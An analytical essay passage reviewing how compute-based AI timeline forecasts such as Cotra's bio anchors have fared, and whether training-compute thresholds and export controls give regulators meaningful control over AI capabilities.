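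The estimates conflict because, relative to researchers' wages, the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. But if they spent a growing share on experiments even as those became more expensive, they must have found experiments hard to replace.

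Neither number deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, and several of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and similar sources. The companies didn't report their research compute either, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute in every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. Fixing the ratio also makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. When the regression holds training compute fixed, compute per employee can change only through the number of employees. The near-zero estimate therefore shows that staff numbers hardly responded to relative prices, and Whitfill and Wu concede that the estimate could be badly wrong.

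The elasticity matters so much because it changes the condition for an explosion. In their model, algorithms of quality A improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ measures whether past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find, and λ (at most 1) accounts for the inefficiency of many researchers working at once. If the elasticity is above 1, the growing AI workforce keeps raising F, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. Earlier studies found this possible, though their evidence was mixed. If the elasticity is below 1, F reaches its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. If φ did exceed 1, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

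People can be the bottleneck as well. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do only a fraction α of research tasks and humans do the rest. With human labour L and an elasticity below 1, research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

even with unlimited compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half the tasks allows at most four times the capacity of the human researchers alone, while automating 90% allows up to 100 times. Here the last few tasks matter far more than another data centre.

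Cunningham and colleagues treat labour as one possible bottleneck, alongside the compute needed for experiments, for training AI systems and for running them. As their equation with min(A, T) shows, training compute can be a bottleneck because automated researchers might find excellent algorithms that do little good until somebody builds the data centres to use them. Two of the nine economists who wrote the Cunningham paper explain their interest in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They want to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate.

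According to Epoch AI's review, earlier studies of an explosion made two errors with opposite effects. Many assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year. Raising this to tenfold makes each hour of research look more productive and an explosion more likely. But they also credited researchers with gains that may have come from training larger models, and correcting for this makes an explosion less likely. On balance, the review leans against an explosion, but it gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

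Laboratories may also need scale less in future than their past dependence on it suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they knew larger runs were coming. If the supply of chips stopped growing, human or automated researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist, because the leading laboratories' compute grew throughout.

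## How compute-based forecasts have fared

Cotra's median date is still more than two decades away, so nobody can score it yet. But she reached it by forecasting several measurable quantities, and by 2025 there were figures to compare with most of them.

### Cotra's inputs and what happened

According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run by 2025 would cost $1 billion. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by 2025. Together, these figures imply that she expected the largest run by then to use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

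| Input | Cotra's 2020 forecast | Later observed | Effect on her dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | halves about every 8 months | too late |
| Compute per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | more than 3.8 × 10¹⁸ by 2023, at chip prices | too late |
| Cost of the most expensive run by 2025 | $1 billion | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 | slightly too early |
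| Largest run by 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 | almost none |

The $400 million figure is an Epoch AI estimate that John Crox quotes under his *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), a re-run of Davidson's model. Grok 4 used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4.5 and may have cost more, so the spending forecast could be more accurate than it appears in the table.

The hardware row is hard to reconcile with the others, because at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, GPT-4.5 would have cost only about $55 million. The hardware figure probably reflects a chip's price spread over years of work at full speed, while the training cost reflects a developer's bill, which also covers networking, electricity and idle time. GPT-4.5's own ratio is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to what Cotra forecast in 2020. Her forecast of FLOP per dollar was therefore far too low for chip prices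 but about right for the cost of a large run.

Her forecast for the largest training run implied growth of about fivefold a year from AlphaStar in 2019, the same rate that Epoch AI later measured. She clearly underestimated progress in algorithmic efficiency, which improved about threefold a year even by cautious estimates.

Cotra's medium-horizon estimate requires a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. By a rough calculation, her assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms after 2025 close the gap between the largest run and this requirement by 1.4 doublings a year. If runs keep growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the gap closes by 3.9 doublings a year, and the requirement is met sooner.

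| Position in 2025 | Growth after 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| as Cotra forecast | as Cotra forecast | 2042 |
| as observed | as Cotra forecast | 2038 |
| as observed | recent rates continue | 2030 |

Correcting the errors that people have measured brings the forecast date forward by only about four years. The other eight years depend on training runs continuing to grow at rates that Cotra expected to end in 2025, when growth in her model falls below twofold a year. Crox thinks the recent pace can last only until around 2030, because each new generation of data centres would by then cost a company hundreds of billions of dollars.

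### Cotra's own revisions

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Raising the 2036 figure from 15% to 35% implies she judged what she had learned in two years to be about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't.

The most important change was to what Cotra counted as transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up the field tenfold could help them do it in one. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. The 2040 median is therefore partly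 a forecast of an easier event, and the ten-year shift overstates how much she changed her mind about the original one.

She also lowered her estimate of the compute needed for training. She had seen little evidence that models could be trained with little compute to learn as efficiently as people, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to, because coding models could speed up AI research by doing tasks similar to those they had been trained on. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with an effective horizon of about one second.

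Her hardware correction was a one-time adjustment. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price, and utilisation was 1.5 times higher, so she concluded that her estimated price for 2020 had been nearly ten times too high. GPT-4.5's cost suggests that this correction may be too large when applied to the total cost of a training run.

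One discovery pushed Cotra's dates later. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that developers could get more from a compute budget by using more data. Because Cotra fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain, the need for more data raised her compute requirement. A reader objected that developers could still train models the old way, so a better method should only bring the date closer. The objection is sound if the goal is a given level of performance. It fails only if a transformative model must be about as large as Cotra thought, which is the assumption Yudkowsky had attacked.

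Cotra acknowledged the pressures on her judgement. People constantly told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would consider them too early.

### The forecasting tournament

A group of generalist forecasters gave inputs that implied much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, and 89 experts on threats to humanity's survival. Some of the tournament's questions were close to the inputs of Cotra's model, so Hadshar could run it with the participants' answers.

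| | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
| Price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years (2 at first) | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

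The questions didn't match perfectly. For example, the tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. But some superforecasters also worked from old data and predicted future prices higher than those already available. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had exceeded the superforecasters' predictions for both compute per dollar and the most expensive run, even though the superforecasters made their predictions after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. GPT-4.5, which came out two months after the end of 2024, cost more than ten times their figure for the most expensive run.

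The superforecasters arrived at a later date mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly, which was among their worst forecasts. They were more accurate than Cotra only on algorithms, where they had to predict progress on a single image-recognition test. Forecasting from compute therefore didn't cause the underestimate, since the superforecasters didn't have to accept Cotra's premise and underestimated the same quantities by more than she did.

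The superforecasters also disagreed with the model itself. With their inputs, it gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave 3.75%. They gave this lower figure even though the tournament set an easier milestone, counting any year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak, whereas Cotra's definition implies growth of about 32% a year. The gap is wider still for Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which gives 53% by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. The superforecasters must have thought that transformative AI needs far more compute than these models assume, or that something other than compute would hold it back.

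### Alexander's retrospective and a reply

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends most of Cotra's approach. He says that forecasters like her expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with physical compute contributing 3.6-fold and better algorithms threefold. He attributes most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed slower progress than the AlexNet record showed, because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved. Alexander replies that AlexNet's task was easy and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while methods at the frontier had much more room to improve.

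Alexander also reports a criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra gave a wide range for the compute requirement but single values for how quickly prices and algorithms would improve. This made her model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

Alexander calls Cotra's conclusion twenty years too late based on other people's current forecasts, which could also be wrong. He also claims that correcting two growth rates would have produced a prescient forecast. His evidence is Crox's re-run of Davidson's model, but besides changing the growth rates, Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This assumption cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

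| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| none | 2040 |
| faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| lower requirement | 2032 |
| both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement had the larger effect, and it depends on a figure that Crox says is hard to support with evidence. (His overall average, after considering a range of scenarios, is 2030.) So Alexander's source supports his diagnosis of the growth rates, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model was sound.

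*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that estimating the compute requirement was always the hard part. A rough estimate can work well when each input is roughly right. If five inputs are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one input could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, the product could be too.

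The reply also attacks Alexander's defence of the more exotic anchors. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. The reply compares this to a growth forecast that allows for the Second Coming at one extreme and helpful aliens at the other. Even if the middle of that forecast looked sensible, a finance minister would have good reason to doubt the economist who produced it.

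This is a fair criticism of the method, but the reply also claims that Cotra got the requirement seriously wrong. Nobody can know that yet, because whether her estimate was too high depends on whether the systems of 2026 are close to transformative AI or still a factor of many thousands away from it.

The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's predicted change of paradigm has happened. Alexander thinks the reasoning models of 2024 only modestly changed a predictable trend. According to the reply, they are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, since they let GPT-5 improve without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. A commenter who sides with Cotra answers that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Either way, the new method worked on language models that scaling had already made capable, so its success is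 a poor test of whether AI could advance without scaling.

### Three ways to be wrong

A forecast like Cotra's can be wrong about its inputs, about how much compute advanced AI requires, or about whether advanced AI will arrive when that compute becomes affordable. So far the record is a good test only of the inputs.

Training runs have begun to test the lowest compute requirements in Cotra's 2020 forecast. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸, yet the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years, as it would be expected to with transformative AI. This counts against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon anchor, with a weight of 20% and a median of 10³¹, will be a better test. At recent rates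 of growth, the largest training run would reach the equivalent of that in 2027 or 2028.

Failing such a test would not refute the timing claim, because if developers reached the estimated compute requirement and nothing transformative happened, a forecaster could say the estimate was too low. Cotra's tenfold increase in the lifetime median was a reasonable adjustment of this kind, but it shows why testing the timing claim requires an estimate that doesn't depend on whether transformative AI has arrived.

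A correct date wouldn't confirm the premise either, because errors can cancel. In the earlier calculation, Cotra's compute requirement and continued fast growth gave 2030. A requirement a thousand times lower, with growth slowing in 2025 to the pace she expected, gives about 2031. If transformative AI arrived around then, the date alone couldn't show which account was right. It would also be consistent with the view of Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Cotra did but rejected her whole method. Budgets and research staff have grown along with compute, so AI that depended mainly on the number of good researchers might arrive at about the same time.

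### From brains to coding speed

Some forecasters have kept Cotra's framework but dropped its comparisons to biology. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, praised her model but used his own estimates of the compute needed. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. The group forecasts an *automated coder*, a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a much narrower milestone than transformative AI.

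The AI Futures Project's original model set the compute requirement for an automated coder from METR's measurements of task length, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI can complete. But the forecasters didn't know what task length an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough, and they disagreed about how sharply the trend would accelerate. In its August 2026 update, the project therefore added measures of how much AI speeds up coding and how much revenue the leading AI company earns.

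Coding speed-up gets the most weight. If U is the speed at which engineers work with AI, as a multiple of their speed without it, the simplest version assumes that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((U at the milestone − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. The current speed-up is surprisingly uncertain, and that uncertainty shifts the milestone's date by years.

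| Speed-up now | Basis | Months remaining | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | low end of a METR study | 44 | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 | autumn 2027 |

Both measurements are probably biased. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may overrate their own tools. A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that even a very large speed-up for human programmers doesn't show that the AI can work without them.

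The group fits a curve relating revenue to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. This method still requires a guess about how much the leading company will earn when it has an automated coder, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

The full model still includes compute. It uses each of the three measures to set the effective compute that an automated coder would need, then projects how chips, human researchers and automated research will increase effective compute. On this view, observations of AI at work determine how far away the milestone is, and compute helps determine how fast AI approaches it. The simple formula doesn't include compute, yet the group says it gives similar results. Compute therefore matters most when its growth changes, for example if data-centre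 construction slows or a government limits training.

The group also has doubts about the proxy claim, writing that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now shows the Capabilities Index by default, although in the model, the index is still a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute.

All three measures gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for each measure and ran them through the same model, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from his model, but lowered it to 60% because it seemed too confident. All the group's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible,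 with no deliberate slowdown.

### What expert panels expect

A larger panel of forecasters expects much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

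The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The widely quoted median of 2050 is conditional on that agreement. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance of no agreement this century moves the experts' median to somewhere around 2057, though medians from different questions can't be combined exactly.

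These dates are not directly comparable with those of the AI Futures Project. An automated coder could exist for years before AI outperformed most professionals in every office occupation, and the panel had to allow for regulation and other delays. These differences explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts suggest that it may be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, more than double the figure when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also cites an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated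 progress on three benchmarks, including MMLU. These results give reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but doing well on a benchmark is much easier than doing nearly all the work of every office profession.

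## Whether control of compute gives control of AI capabilities

The claim that control of compute gives control of AI capabilities doesn't depend on forecasting dates correctly. Withholding chips works only if the capability a government worries about takes more compute than the people it wants to stop can get. Every year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed and cheaper chips let people get more of it, so the value of control depends on how long it lasts and what a government can do with it in the meantime.

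### A fixed threshold and a falling requirement

If an ability takes C₀ operations to train today, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of a each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / a^t

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The first three rates are estimates of algorithmic progress from the earlier comparison of compute and algorithms, and the last is Aaron Scher's best guess for catch-up progress.

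| Annual fall in the requirement | Needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months |

Scher's rate is the most relevant here because a regulator wants to know how soon someone else can repeat an achievement by any route, and the rate includes distillation. A tenfold fall in the compute needed for an ability is enough to take it from California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to the EU's 10²⁵.

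Falling chip prices add to this. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about $520 million in early 2024. If each year the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold and chips deliver 49% more computation per dollar, the same capability costs about $26 million two years later. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year instead, it costs about $6.5 million.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build controls into chips, calls this erosion the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. But a fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because developers keep training larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. The threshold could therefore cover dozens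 of unremarkable models and still exclude one with the ability that first worried lawmakers.

### Why efficiency also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer the main reply to the erosion argument. They combine the effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms into one measure, the performance a developer gets per dollar of training compute, which has risen quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

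As efficiency rises, more people can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the *performance effect*). Critics of compute governance usually stress the access effect. Pilz and colleagues point out that the companies with the most compute also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach each new ability first.

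Suppose, for illustration, that an AI capability costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost falls 4.5-fold a year. A company with $50 million can afford it in two years, and a research group with $1 million can afford it in about four and a half. But by the time the company can afford it, the leader's $1 billion buys 20 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, so the leader is still ahead by the same factor.

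In practice, the leading companies have done better than that. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the companies that already had the most compute. The leaders have also become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, so smaller developers had to wait for leaks, for people to change jobs, or for someone else to have the same idea.

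The reply holds only while extra performance is useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a company with a thousand times the compute would gain almost nothing by improving on that. Once leaders approach such a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so other developers catch up.

Dangerous abilities raise a similar problem, because being ahead improves safety only if a better model can protect people from a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security, where a leading model might find software flaws before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

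Leading developers can also give away their advantage. When Meta released the parameters of Llama 2, anyone could use the model without paying for its training, and Meta could not take it back. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the same benefit. Compute may therefore determine who discovers a capability but not who ends up with it. This is much weaker than the claim that control of compute gives control of capabilities, but it still helps a regulator decide which companies to watch.

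### Compute as a first filter

In a 2024 essay, Hooker argues that compute thresholds don't do even this job well, and calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her complaint about the numbers is hard to answer, because neither the US government nor the EU explained why it chose its figure (10²⁶ and 10²⁵ operations respectively). Some harms do grow with a model's size, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, but researchers had already found them in models trained with far less compute than either threshold. Counting operations also doesn't distinguish a model that has had safety training from one that hasn't.

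Hooker also finds the measure badly specified. It is unclear whether a system that passes a question through several models counts as one model or several, or how to count an *ensemble* of separately trained models. A single threshold also affects fields unequally. Developers need extra compute for each language they add to a model, so a threshold can penalise those who serve more languages. The US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, but this did not apply to general models with biological abilities. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that lower threshold sixfold but did not seem much riskier than its predecessors.

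*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concedes that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute is related to a model's loss, loss to its abilities, and abilities to the risk it poses, but none of these relationships is tight. As a rough illustration, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and the errors in each link were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

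They defend thresholds only as an initial filter. Exceeding one should trigger duties such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results should then determine which safety measures the developer must take. Other laws work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though passing that number doesn't mean a platform is harmful.

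Heim and Koessler argue that Hooker overlooks the use of compute thresholds as a filter and misdescribes the laws she criticises. They are partly right. The EU's threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the executive order mainly required reports. But her objection doesn't depend on how the laws treat models above the threshold, because a filter can also fail by missing risky models below it.

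When a compute threshold is used as a filter, the share of dangerous models it misses matters far more than the overall correlation between compute and risk. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a threshold catches 50 models, including nine of the ten. The threshold is a very good filter, because officials can test 50 models instead of 1,000 and miss only one dangerous model, even though it is a poor measure of danger, since 41 of the 50 are harmless. If better methods then move four more dangerous models below the threshold, officials still have to test 46 models but miss five of the ten dangerous ones.

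Hooker's evidence is of little help in estimating that rate. Her best-known comparison is between Llama 3 8B and the much larger Falcon 180B, but training Falcon took only about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both models fall below both thresholds. She also reports that the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. This supports the erosion argument by showing how much small models can improve, but it doesn't show that any of them had an ability regulators should have examined.

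Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the filter on the grounds that the frontier language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. This was a reasonable summary when GPT-4 was current, but GPT-5 later outperformed GPT-4.5 with, very probably, less compute. That is little evidence against the filter if both models were above 10²⁵ FLOP, as seems likely. The filter only has to place the leading models above the threshold, which is easier than ranking them correctly.

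Heim and Koessler's best argument is about timing. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists or count its users until it is on sale. Protection against theft has to be in place during training, so a security rule needs a measure available by then. They find that the alternatives that are better proxies for risk are also much harder to measure early.

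Both sides want the thresholds to change over time. Hooker proposes a *dynamic threshold*, set at a percentile of the models released that year, along with a risk index that combines several measures. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company whose research laboratory she led, also recommends dynamic thresholds to lawmakers. A percentile would keep up with the frontier, but it wouldn't limit the regulator's workload. The top 5% would be five models in a year with 100 releases and 50 in a year with 1,000.

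### Inference compute

A threshold on training compute assumes that a model's abilities are more or less settled when training ends. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thinks reasoning models undermine this assumption. Earlier studies suggest that giving a model ten times the inference compute often helps as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by between three and ten. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude (powers of ten):

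effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × extra orders of inference compute

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would be close to one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), although its training compute was only a tenth of the EU's threshold. If the coefficient were 0.5 or 1 instead of 0.7, the equivalent would be 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP. The rule is too rough for a regulator to base a legal duty on it.

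Ord writes that many methods of using more inference compute stop helping beyond some limit, and that someone who gave GPT-4 100,000 times its usual compute would probably waste most of it. Developers were raising these limits quickly when he wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without its performance levelling off. Longer reasoning also helps much more with some tasks than with others. It is most useful where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, or where a person would need a long time to think.

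The total compute needed for longer reasoning depends on how often someone uses it. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio would have about 90 billion parameters. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, an answer with 10,000 times as much reasoning takes 10 million. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or under two hours on one H100 at 30% utilisation. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real time might be several times longer. One person could still afford this for a few important questions, but a million such answers would take more compute than training the model did.

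Inference scaling therefore makes the training threshold less useful while making chips more valuable for other purposes. Ord describes several of these effects. If a model needs 100 times the inference compute for each task, the developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many tasks when the model is first ready. A stolen model is worth less, because the thief still has to pay to run it. For the same reason, an open model spreads dangerous abilities less widely if few users can afford the chips to run it at full strength. This qualifies the argument that regulators must act at the training stage because running a copy costs little, since that might be true only of copies run below full strength.

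Regulators would find inference harder to detect than training, because a company can divide inference among many smaller sites, while a large training run works best in one place. Ord concludes that looking for the biggest data centres would become a less reliable way to find the most capable AI.

He doesn't think that adding inference compute to the threshold would work. The present rules are meant to identify dangerous models, and a threshold that included inference would depend on what each user did with a model. He suggests that the rules could instead cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus those above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, that were trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would catch more of the dangerous models but raise a harder legal question about which training counts.

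*Beyond Training* (2026) finds much the same view across recent work on governance. In this view, thresholds remain useful for deciding which models to examine, but governments also need rules that apply when models run. The paper sorts possible mechanisms by whether they monitor inference, verify claims about it or enforce limits on it, and rates how close each is to working. It says that the engineers who develop such tools and the policy researchers who call for them mostly ignore each other.

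### Moving ability from one model to another

Developers can also use inference compute during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The network on its own could suggest a move and estimate who was winning. A search then called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which produced a stronger player but used much more compute. DeepMind had this stronger player play 25,000 games against itself and trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated until the system had played 4.9 million games.

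At the end of training, the network with search had an Elo rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. The network without any search reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had built part of the benefit of search into the network, which could then use it with almost no extra compute. If language models can improve in this way, a company might advance quickly without releasing anything, and outsiders would have little idea how good its best model was. Ord isn't sure this would work, since the gains might stop early or hold only for subjects with checkable answers. He thinks the possibility makes it very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current models can do.

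This kind of training at least appears in the developer's own total. Distillation is harder to capture with a compute threshold, because the follower's total leaves out the compute used to train the original model. The EU's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but that amount can be tiny. Generating a billion tokens of worked answers with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.02% of the EU threshold, while training that model may have taken 10²⁶ FLOP.

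Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and they knew of only one case, a small robotics model, where it took more than about 14%. They expected later improvements to make models better, but not enough to skip whole generations of scaling, and suggested that regulators might add a tenfold safety margin. Epoch AI has estimated that reasoning methods cut the necessary pre-training compute to about a tenth, which would use up that entire margin.

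### Europe's review of its threshold

Heim returned to the question in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that doesn't represent the Commission's position. He and his coauthors warn that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because of inference compute, synthetic data and self-play. They recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to a released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They also say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

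Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, but they think regulators should use it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms make that increasingly difficult. A threshold that 165 models may exceed by the end of 2028 is poorly suited to this narrower purpose. Regulators who followed this advice would give up on catching abilities that are dangerous at a fixed level. A developer planning a training run also can't be sure whether the model will be in the top 20, so a strict ranking would lose some of the early certainty that makes compute attractive.

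*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025, for the news service MLex) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. A higher threshold would help officials focus on the most advanced models, but it would not catch a capability that takes less compute to reach each year.

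The Commission's power to designate individual models below the threshold would be the obvious way to deal with a capable distilled model. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission gave lower priority in its 2026 plans to setting out the criteria for designation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. The original case for compute thresholds assumed that officials would update them and add better measures. A threshold unchanged since 2023, with no working way to designate models below it, is much closer to what Hooker criticised.

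### DeepSeek and the export controls

Export controls test the lever claim more directly, because the United States has tried to deny China advanced chips since October 2022. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, both free to download. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which it priced at about $5.6 million. The run used H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips.

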